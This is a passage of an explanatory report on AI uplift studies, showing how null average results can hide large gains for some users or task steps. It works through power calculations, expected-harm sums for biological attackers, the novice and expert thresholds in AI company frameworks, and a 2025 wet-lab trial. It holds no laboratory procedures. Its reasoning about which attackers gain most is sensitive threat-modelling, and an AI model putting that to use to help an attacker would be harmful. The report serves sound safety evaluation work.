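# Null average effects that hide AI uplift for some users or some tasks

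## What an uplift study measures and how its average can hide large gains

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how far access to an AI system improves what people can do. Researchers have run such studies on programming, legal work and customer service. Many others examine misuse by testing whether a chatbot would help someone with little training carry out dangerous laboratory work or a cyberattack. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had experience running uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them, seven of which dealt with misuse in some form. Results from uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about which AI models to release and with what safeguards.

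"Uplift" is how much better a person can do something with an AI system than without it. Most studies summarize it as one number, the difference in average results between people who had the AI and people who did not. When that number is small, the headline is usually some version of "no significant uplift", which can be accurate even if a few participants gained a great deal.

### How the trial works

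In an uplift study, researchers recruit participants and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the AI system and the internet, and the other gets only the internet. Both attempt the same task. Graders score the results, preferably without knowing who had the AI, and the researchers subtract the internet-only group's mean score from the AI group's.

Assigning participants by coin toss spreads talent, experience and motivation evenly between the groups, apart from luck, so any difference beyond luck should come from the AI. The internet-only group shows what people could do without the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, describes this comparison group as a frequent choice in safety testing. Keeping AI out of this group is getting harder, because search engines now have AI built in and participants can open a commercial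 chatbot at home. If that AI helps them, the measured difference between the groups shrinks.

A study also needs an estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, which specifies the people, the outcome and the comparison. An example is "the mean score on a two-day planning task among biology undergraduates offered a particular model, minus the mean score among similar undergraduates with web search alone". A study with different people, a different outcome or a different comparison would answer a different question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers fix the estimand before they collect data, because otherwise they can drift towards whichever version gives the more favourable result. Because the example covers everyone "offered" the model, a participant who never opens it still counts towards the AI group's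 mean.

Ideally, an uplift study would measure the individual effect, which is one person's outcome with the AI minus the same person's outcome without it. If Maria would score 12 points with the AI and 8 without, her individual effect is 4 points. But nobody can observe both scores. Testing Maria twice doesn't solve the problem, because practice on the first attempt changes her score on the second. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a primer for mental health researchers, explains why both outcomes can't be observed for patients and treatments.

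So the trial compares Maria's group with other people, which doesn't show the AI's effect on each person. The average effect is the mean outcome if everyone in the study had the AI minus the mean outcome if no one did, and it equals the average of the individual effects. Random assignment makes the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes an unbiased estimate of it. *Causal quartets* (2023), a paper on how treatment effects vary between people, says that one of the good reasons for the traditional interest in averages is that the data can estimate them.

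### A null result with large gains inside it

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, people without the AI score 10 points on average on a test. The standard deviation is 2, so roughly two-thirds of them score within 2 points of the mean. The AI adds 4 points for five of the 100 people who have it and does nothing for the other 95. A gain of 4 points would move an average participant past about 98% of the people working without AI. But the five gains total 20 points, which raises the mean of the whole group by only 0.2, from 10.0 to 10.2.

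Whether a difference of 0.2 stands out depends on how far apart two group means tend to fall through luck alone. The standard error measures this:

√(2²/100 + 2²/100) ≈ 0.28

The five large gains slightly widen the spread of scores in the AI group. This brings the standard error to about 0.3, which is larger than the effect.

Suppose the researchers observe exactly the true difference of 0.2 points. Their 95% confidence interval, a range built so that it would contain the true average effect in 95% of repeated trials, runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 points. Their p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if the AI had no effect, is about 0.5. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the researchers report a null result, meaning the difference is too small relative to its uncertainty to count as significant.

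A trial this small was always likely to miss the effect. Power is the probability that a study of a given size detects an effect of a given size. For an average effect of 0.2, this trial's power is about 10%, so about nine in ten such trials would miss it. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take some 1,700 people per group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants in total, and only three had more than 1,000. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter significance threshold, 0.005, for novel claims about what AI does. That is a reasonable way to limit false positives in a young field, but it would cut the power in this example to under 2%.

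The scores would not identify the five participants the AI helped, either. A participant whom the AI lifted from 8 to 12 looks the same as the roughly 16 people in every 100 who reach 12 unaided. An AI that gave every user 0.2 points would produce the same difference between the means, although it would raise very different concerns. *Causal quartets* illustrates this with sets of four graphs that share one average effect but have quite different patterns of individual effects. The graphs also suggest why average effects are so often smaller than people expected. Anyone who had watched one of the five at work would have expected an average gain of 4 points rather than the 0.2 the trial found.

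### From "not significant" to "nobody gained"

Reading a null result as "nobody gained" takes two inferences, and both can fail.

One mistake is to conclude from a non-significant result that the average effect is zero. Statisticians largely agree that this is an error. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write and review papers, notes that a non-significant p-value cannot distinguish between no effect and data too insensitive to show one. *Statistical significance and its critics* defends significance tests against calls to retire them, but still describes the inference as a well-known fallacy, because a test may be unlikely to give a significant result even where meaningful effects exist. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* adds that effects of exactly zero hardly ever occur, so a larger sample would very probably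 have made the result significant. That may well be true, but the size of the effect is what matters, since no one would change a release decision over an average gain of a hundredth of a point.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that a conventional p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it, and recommends other tools for arguing that an effect is small. One is the equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies inside a range that the researchers consider too small to matter. Suppose the researchers in the example had declared beforehand that an average effect of less than 1 point in either direction was unimportant. Their whole interval, −0.4 to 0.8, lies inside that range, so they could fairly claim to have shown that the average effect is negligible.

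Five people would still have gained 4 points each, so a negligible average effect does not mean that nobody's effect is large. Better statistics for the average do not fix this problem, though the upper end of the interval limits how much the hidden gains can add up to.

A positive average can hide as much variation as a null one. In the uplift study in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five participants tried to reproduce the computations behind 20 published papers, with and without AI agents. The estimated benefit was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to examine uneven effects closely, and the paper acknowledges that the agents might help substantially in some scientific fields and not in others. This report gives null results more attention because people are tempted to stop looking after one.

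### Five explanations for a null average

A null average can hide large gains in four ways: only a few people gain; some people's gains cancel others' losses; help at one step of a task is lost at a later step; or the study did not recruit the people who would gain. It is also always possible that the AI did not help.

In the 5% example, few people gain, and a likely reason in practice is skill with the tool. Paskov and colleagues interviewed an expert at an AI company who expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. If only a handful of participants already know how to get good work out of a chatbot, only a handful will gain, and those who barely open it will lower the average further. A much larger trial would detect the average effect, since it is small but above zero.

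If half the users gain 2 points and half lose 2, the average effect is zero, and a trial of a million people would only measure that zero very precisely. The textbook section *Need for individual causal effects* gives a table of eight imaginary patients and the years that each would live with and without a new operation. Three of them gain one or two years, five lose between three and six, and the average is a loss of two years. A surgeon who went by the average would deny the operation to the three people it helps. AI can cause losses by giving wrong answers. A participant who spots a bad suggestion discards it and benefits from the good ones, while another follows it and loses a week. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the spread of errors and a drop in effort among the failures that researchers should anticipate, and warns that an average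 near zero can occur alongside large positive or negative effects in some subgroups.

A study that measures only whether people finish a task can miss large gains on an early step. Suppose that 40 of 100 people get through the first step of a procedure without AI and 80 of 100 with it, and that only one in 20 of those who get through can manage the rest, with or without AI. Two people would finish without AI and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers who recorded only who finished would report a null result, although AI doubled the number who got through the first step. Something like this may have happened in a 2025 wet-laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in completion of the main sequence of tasks, but people with AI made more progress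 through the intermediate steps.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues from the way such procedures work that researchers should measure success at several key points and describe how the AI changes people's behaviour, rather than treat uplift as a single yes-or-no question. The advice to measure more seems sound, but dropping the yes-or-no question is more debatable, because someone deciding on safeguards may care only about whether people complete the procedure. If the AI's help doesn't get anyone that far, it doesn't yet cause the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent, but it could once a better model or a skilled friend removes the later obstacle.

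A study's average also leaves out people who never took part. Researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, so they use students and professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. One expert told Paskov and colleagues of a study of AI in legal work that used law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. A trial of experts on a task that they already do almost perfectly will find no gain, because their scores have little room to rise. Novices might still gain a lot on the same task. Conversely, novices may be unable to use advice that would be valuable to a trained biologist. Adding more participants of the same kind does not solve these problems. According to an essay on the 2025 trial published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studies of expert teams will be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research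 is harder to define. Studies also leave out some tasks, and another expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

The remaining possibility is that the AI did not help, perhaps because the model was too weak or was good at things the task did not require. This explanation deserves serious consideration even though averages can hide gains. In the example, a difference of 0.2 is only about 1.2 times as likely if five people in 100 gained 4 points as it is if nobody gained anything. The average alone hardly favours either explanation, so a claim that five people gained needs other evidence.

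## Deciding whose uplift matters

Even if the researchers became confident from other evidence that five participants in the hypothetical trial had each gained 4 points, they would still have to decide how much those five people's gains matter. An employer buying the AI system for its whole staff could reasonably care only about the average. Someone worried about a biological attack would want to know who the five are and whether people like them might attempt one.

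Deciding whose uplift matters requires a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, how, and what stands in their way. METR's essay on the 2025 wet-laboratory trial acknowledges that the trial directly tested only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. A null result for novices is weak evidence about threat models that involve trained biologists or whole teams.

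### Why the best-placed users might matter most

Attackers choose to attack, and people who think they can succeed seem more likely to do so, which means attackers are not a random sample of the public or of the students who sign up for trials. If the five people who gained in the hypothetical trial were ten times as likely as the others to attempt an attack, they would make up about a third of the attackers, and the average gain among attackers would be about 1.4 points, seven times the trial average. Self-selection could also work the other way, since skilled biologists have careers to lose and incompetent people often overrate themselves.

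Attackers can also keep trying. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The essay concedes that such trials miss the attacker's persistence, as well as access to materials and tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

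1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in 100. If AI raises the chance per attempt to 2%, 100 attempts give 87%. A trial in which each participant tries once would need about 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 2%.

The chance of at least one success is the relevant figure when a single success can do terrible damage. A virus is the usual example, because it could spread far beyond its first target. For most crimes, such as burglary, a second success does about as much harm as the first.

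Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds. Someone who has failed 20 times for lack of a particular skill will probably fail the next time too. Suppose half of all attackers have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance at all. The average is still 1%, but an attacker picked at random who makes 100 attempts has a 43% chance of success, down from 63%. If 100 different attackers from the same mixture try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, almost the same as the original 63%. So the possibility that one success is enough does not by itself make the most capable attacker more important than the average one. The capable attacker matters more if capable people are more likely to try, keep trying for longer or find others to help them.

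Help from others can make a large difference, because a team needs only one member who can do each step. If a procedure has four steps and each person has a 30% chance of being able to do any given step, someone working alone has a 0.8% chance of being able to do all four, and a team of five has a 48% chance. An AI as useful as one extra team member would raise the lone worker's chance to about 7% and the team's to 61%. The lone worker's chance grows eightfold, but the team gains 13 percentage points, compared with six for the lone worker. These figures assume that the members' skills are unrelated, so a team with overlapping skills, such as five friends from the same university course, would do worse. A trial that tests only individuals cannot measure the team's gain.

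### Adding up the expected harm

These considerations pull in different directions, so it helps to write them as a sum. For each group of people,

expected added harm = number of people × share with intent × change in success probability × damage per success

and the total is the sum over all the groups. "Share with intent" means the share who would actually make an attempt. The change in success probability is the average effect of the AI within that group, so this is the only factor that an uplift study measures.

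A commenter in an online discussion of the 2025 trial offered figures for the first two factors. The commenter assumed that one person in a million would want to kill millions of people if given the chance. The United States has about 300 million people and, by the commenter's figures, 200,000 people with biology PhDs. At that rate, about 300 novices and 0.2 experts would have the intent.

The table below adds a middle group of 3 million people with some laboratory training, three of whom have intent. These figures are invented, as are the gains and the damage. One unit of damage is the damage from one successful attack by a novice, and everyone with intent is assumed to try once.

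| Group | People with intent | Rise in chance of success | Damage per success | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 300 | 0.1 percentage points | 1 | 0.30 |
| Partly trained | 3 | 5 percentage points | 3 | 0.45 |
| Experts | 0.2 | 10 percentage points | 10 | 0.20 |

The partly trained come first here, although novices outnumber them a hundred to one. Changing one assumption at a time is enough to put any of the three groups at the top:

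| Assumption changed | Novices | Partly trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Novices gain 0.2 points instead of 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Every success does the same damage | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Intent is ten times as common among experts | 0.30 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| Experts gain only 1 point | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

An experiment could settle little of this. Novices overtake the partly trained if the novices' gain is 0.2 percentage points rather than 0.1, and no realistic trial could tell those two gains apart. Even if nobody succeeded without AI, detecting a 0.1% success rate with it would take roughly 8,000 people per group.

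Uplift studies do not measure intent. Anthropic notes that governments know more than companies about what potential attackers plan and want, which is a good reason for the two to work on threat models together. An estimate that one in a million people in every group intends mass murder is a placeholder. If experts are more or less inclined to mass murder than other people, the ranking of whose uplift matters most changes.

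Damage may be the most skewed factor. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on earlier estimates that a chemical or biological terrorist attack with ten times as many deaths is about a third as likely. If so, each tenfold size band contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the band below, and most of the expected harm comes from the rare largest attacks. A group that could carry out attacks that large should get a high damage figure, even if the group is tiny. The paper calls its extrapolation from this pattern "naive", and anyone who uses it to justify a focus on experts also has to show that experts are the ones who would carry out the largest attacks.

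### Novices outnumber experts

The commenter concluded that novices may matter more because there are so many of them. This is a serious objection to the focus on capable users. If every success did the same damage, a gain of 0.01 percentage points among the 300 novices would add as much expected harm as a gain of 15 points among the 0.2 experts.

But that calculation works only if the novices' gain is above zero, and some obstacles may stop novices completely. In the Combating Terrorism Center's interview *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy cites a cultural prohibition on weaponizing biology, the difficulties beginners face, and the tacit knowledge people have traditionally picked up through something like an apprenticeship. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* goes further and counts the threat from amateur biologists among the "myths" it challenges. If a novice always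 fails at a step where AI gives no help, AI adds nothing to the novice's chance of success, and multiplying that gain by 300 still gives zero.

There is a little evidence that tacit knowledge is not an insurmountable barrier. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without AI. A pilot with eight people and basic protocols cannot show how novices would handle a long, difficult procedure, so the uplift in the novices' row of the table could still be anywhere from zero to the largest of the three.

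People who favour studying experts have two answers to the argument from numbers. One is that gains among trained people would give an earlier warning. A model will help partly trained people past the particular points where they are stuck long before it can take a complete beginner through a whole procedure, so a company that waits for novices to succeed would be acting late. The sum above leaves this out because it describes one model at one moment.

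I expect the order in which users benefit to depend on the model's knowledge, because a model limited to textbook knowledge helps beginners first and offers experts nothing new.

Models have passed that stage on some tests. According to METR's essay, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts could evidently learn something from a model like this, but a good test score does not show that they would do better work with it.

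The other answer is that an expert's attempt would do more damage. This is plausible, so the first table gives experts a damage figure of 10. But that figure is invented, and if every success did the same damage, the experts' expected added harm would fall from 0.20 to 0.02.

### Experts may not need the help

The most capable users may not gain the most from AI, since they may have little room to improve. A partly trained person who is stuck on one step might go from almost no chance of success to a good chance. Expected added harm depends on how much AI changes a person's chance of success, so a very dangerous person whom AI does not help adds nothing to it.

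The two best-known attackers of recent decades illustrate both sides of this. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members included people with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin with very little success. The US Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior biodefence researcher, carried out the 2001 anthrax letter attacks alone, using his institution's resources. Neither was an untrained loner. But if the Department was right, Ivins already had the skills and the laboratory, so a chatbot could have added little. Aum is the more worrying example when considering AI because it had money, people and scientific training and still failed with both agents.

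Two cases are too few to estimate how common such people are. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an account of a Swiss project with life scientists, includes the view that the 2001 letters were the only large-scale misuse of research up to that time. There is some historical reason to study trained people and teams, but almost no historical basis for filling in the table.

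### How the number of steps changes the ranking

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model of this problem. An actor who intends to cause a biological event must first pass a chain of independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. Even so, if an event occurs in this model, a powerful actor probably caused it. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

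A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 1,000 weak actors each pass any given step half the time, and one powerful actor passes 95% of the time. With 15 steps, the expected number of successes is 0.03 for all the weak actors together and 0.46 for the powerful one. With five steps, the figures are 31 and 0.77. Small differences in ability compound over a long chain, but in a short chain the number of actors matters more.

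People sometimes cite the paper for only half of this. Montague (2023) cites it for the claim that weak actors, as a class, pose most of the danger. That claim fits the model only when the chain is short.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 1% chance of completing a fifth, for an overall chance of 0.7%. An AI that raised the chance on each of the four easy steps to 99% would bring the overall chance to about 1%. An AI that raised the chance on the hard step from 1% to 10% would bring it to 6.6%. A threat model should therefore name the step that stops each group.

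The model uses assumed curves and treats steps as independent, although someone good at one step is usually good at the next. It still suggests that the case for focusing on capable users will not hold indefinitely. When AI carries out steps by itself, a person has fewer left to complete, which shifts the risk towards weak actors, who are more numerous.

### When the plain average is the right estimand

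The plain average is the right measure for a decision when everyone's outcome counts equally and the participants resemble the people the decision affects. If a hospital gives an AI system to all its doctors, the total gain is the number of doctors times the average gain. The average can also suit some studies of misuse, such as one of ordinary would-be fraudsters, because fraud involves many offenders and the losses they cause add up.

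If intent and damage are the same in every group, the expected-harm sum reduces to the total number of people with intent, times the average change in success probability, times the damage. In the row of the second table where every success does the same damage, the total is 0.47, which is 303.2 people times an average rise of 0.155 percentage points. To estimate that average directly, a trial would have to recruit in proportion to the population, and about 99 of every 100 participants would be novices.

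A trial that recruited 50 people from each group would find an average rise of about 5 points, more than 30 times too high, because the result would depend more on the recruitment policy than on any threat. When intent or damage does differ between groups, the average should weight each group by its number of people with intent times the damage that each success would do. In the first table the weights are 300, 9 and 2. In practice it is simpler to estimate each group's effect separately, because readers who disagree about the weights can then apply their own.

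### The danger of an unfalsifiable tail

An appeal to capable users can become an excuse to ignore evidence. Someone can respond to any null result by saying that the trial missed a few exceptional people. If that reply were always accepted, no null result could count as evidence.

The remedy is to specify who will gain, on what task, and by how much before the results come in. A study can't test the claim that someone, somewhere, may gain a lot, but it could contradict the claim that people with two years of laboratory experience will be at least 10 percentage points more likely to complete a particular step. Whoever makes such a claim should also say roughly how many of these people there are and why they would gain when others do not. Positive results also require specifying who gains, because an average gain that comes entirely from people unlike any plausible attacker is not evidence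 of danger.

METR's essay reports that the null result of the 2025 trial surprised most domain experts and superforecasters, and that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. A modest change seems appropriate because the trial tested novices, so it lowers the estimate in one row of the table and leaves the others roughly unchanged.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI separate novices from experts

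The two companies' safety frameworks contain partial threat models, and both treat help to less skilled people separately from help to skilled ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers AI that could significantly help people or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use non-novel weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses the second threshold if a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

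OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar division. Its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers meaningful help that enables "novice" actors to create known threats, and its "Critical" threshold covers enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. A model can also reach Critical by completing the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention, in which case the user's skill hardly matters. Even below the Critical level, OpenAI considers both kinds of user. When it classified its ChatGPT Agent as High, it named help for beginners and help for experts as the two main routes to misuse, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

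These definitions are still changing. Anthropic added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025, and revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to track the threat model more closely (Anthropic, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

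The definitions in these thresholds matter for designing a study to inform them. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes most of the commenter's 300 million Americans and overlaps with the partly trained group in the table. The thresholds also use older baselines than the usual trial does. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A trial whose comparison group uses today's internet, with AI built into the search engine, could find a smaller gain than it would against these baselines.

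A null result among novices is mainly evidence about the lower threshold at each company. Testing the higher thresholds requires studies of experts or well-funded teams. Even for the lower thresholds, neither company specifies what share of people with basic training a model must help. If a model enabled one science graduate in 20 to make a weapon and did nothing for the other 19, a trial could easily find no significant average effect, and the company would have to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

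## Measuring each step: the 2025 wet-laboratory trial

A study can detect that a model helps one science graduate in 20 only if it measures something that the help changes. Counting only the people who finish can miss a large gain at a single step. How useful it is to record every step depends on where the gain occurs.

Suppose a procedure has four steps, which people without AI pass 40%, 50%, 50% and 30% of the time. If passing one step makes nobody more or less likely to pass the next, the chance of finishing is

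0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03

An AI that doubles the pass rate at the first step, from 40% to 80%, also doubles the chance of finishing, but only from 3% to 6%. A trial would need about 750 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise in finishing with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the researchers recorded who passed the first step, about 23 people per group would be enough to detect the rise there.

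Recording every step helps much less when the gain comes late. If the AI instead doubled the pass rate at the last step, from 30% to 60%, the chance of finishing would again be 6%. Detecting that gain takes about 42 people per group at the last step, but only one person in ten reaches it, so the trial would have to start with about 420 per group. The comparison is also fair only because this AI didn't affect the earlier steps. If it had helped weaker people pass them, the AI group would include more of those people at the last step, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

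Small gains can be hard to detect at any single step. If the AI multiplied all four pass rates by 1.2, the chance of finishing all four steps would roughly double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. But a trial would need about 600 people per group to detect the rise from 40% to 48% at the first step. A smaller trial would probably find slightly better results at most steps and a significant difference at none, and luck alone can produce the same pattern.

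### How the trial worked

Most laboratory studies of AI uplift have been too small to detect anything but very large effects. A 2025 pilot randomly assigned ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet laboratory to use either the internet alone or the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model. With five people in each group, a difference in success rates could be statistically significant only if one group had at least four more successes than the other.

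Hong and colleagues' trial, run in the summer of 2025, was about 15 times as large. Active Site, the research nonprofit behind it, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three "core" tasks were cell culture, DNA assembly and the production of a harmless virus. The other two were a pipetting warm-up and RNA measurement.

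All participants had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The internet-only group could use the web, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked.

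Participants then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received no protocol, so they had to find out how to do each task and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators with no role in the assessment collected the samples, and the assessors received samples from both groups mixed together and labelled with codes. The researchers registered their main outcome, success at all three core tasks, before the trial began. They lowered the threshold for virus production after the trial ended, because they had supplied too little material for the original threshold to be realistic. They did this before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour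 either group.

The main outcome still fell short of building a virus, because participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next, obtain their own supplies or set up a laboratory.

### Who finished

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

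| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
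| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Cell culture came closest to a clear effect, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025).

The second p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would give values of roughly 0.1 for all participants and 0.05 for the regular attenders. They also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple tests, and the usual simple correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Finally, attendance came after random assignment. If AI kept some struggling people coming and drove others away, the regular attenders in the two groups would no longer be comparable. Each group had exactly 64 of them, which is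 mildly reassuring but doesn't show that they were similar.

On average, the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. This average includes people who never succeeded, counted as taking the whole study period, so it partly reflects the larger number of successes in the AI group and is not separate evidence that AI made people faster. Still, among those who succeeded, the median number of attempts was three with AI and four without it.

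The AI group did better than the internet-only group on two of the three core tasks, but fewer of its members finished all three. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production had finished all three. In the AI group, 12 people succeeded at DNA assembly and 14 at virus production, but only four succeeded at both. In the internet-only group, 14 succeeded at DNA assembly, nine at virus production and five at both.

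If success at these two tasks were unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both. The actual number was about twice that in one group and three times that in the other, so people who did well at one task tended to do well at the other. Multiplying average pass rates, as in the four-step example, therefore underestimates how many people complete every step when a few people are good at everything. The result also depends heavily on a handful of participants. If two more of the AI users who produced the virus had also assembled the DNA, the headline result would have been six finishers in the AI group against five in the other.

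### Why the trial had so little power

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more participants to finish the core tasks. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would do so. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power with a one-sided test.

| Task | Internet only: assumed | Internet only: observed | With AI: assumed | With AI: observed |
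|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The researchers' assumptions about cell culture were close and, if anything, too pessimistic about AI. The plan was most wrong about DNA assembly. The researchers had expected most people to manage it and AI to raise the success rate by 27 percentage points, but fewer than one in five people in each group succeeded.

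Other people's guesses were also too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions from 77 forecasters who did not yet know the result. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%.

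So few participants finished that the trial could detect only very large effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the finishing rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. The power was 73% for a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17.4%. The AI group would have needed 13 finishers to significantly exceed the internet-only group's five.

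A trial would need about 400 people per group to have 80% power to detect the doubling with a two-sided test. According to METR (2026), the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Much of the cost is fixed, so a trial five times as large would cost less than five times as much, but it would still need laboratory space and eight weeks of supervision for 800 people.

The null result should change someone's mind more if they expected a large effect. If the median forecast of 12% and 27% had been right, the trial would have had about a 76% chance of a significant result, so the null result is evidence against an effect that large. The chance would have been only about 45% under the superforecasters' forecast of 8% and 16%, so a null result would not have been surprising.

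After the forecasters had seen the results, Parry and colleagues asked them again for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 77 forecasters, 65 replied. Among them, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A larger change would not have been justified, because the trial tested only novices and had too little statistical power.

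Active Site plans to repeat the trial as models improve. The forecasters expected about 7% of the AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat. If 5% of the internet-only group finished, a trial would need about 2,200 people per group to detect the difference. A repeat of the same size that measured only completion would therefore have almost no chance of detecting that difference.

### Combining the five tasks

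Analysing the tasks together can give more information from the same participants. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to success and failure on all five tasks, allowing for differences in participants' skill and in task difficulty. They let the effect of AI vary from task to task but assumed that the effects cluster around a common value, so the estimate for a task with few successes also uses data from the other tasks.

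The researchers estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on another similar task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI would help at all.

For the three core tasks together, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio was below 1, at 0.79 (5.2% divided by 6.6%). The two can fall on opposite sides of 1 because the raw ratio depends on nine finishers, while the model also uses the hundreds of other attempts at individual tasks.

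But the model's estimate depends on the assumption that the tasks resemble one another. If AI helps people with the easier tasks and not with the hardest ones, good results at pipetting and cell culture will make the estimate for the whole sequence too high. Five tasks are too few to test that assumption, and the AI group's slightly worse results at DNA assembly are a reason to doubt it. Three other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates, although the estimates for individual tasks differed.

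The 1.42 figure is also an average over participants, because the model combines tasks and does not separate the people who gained from those who did not.

### Scoring people by how far they got

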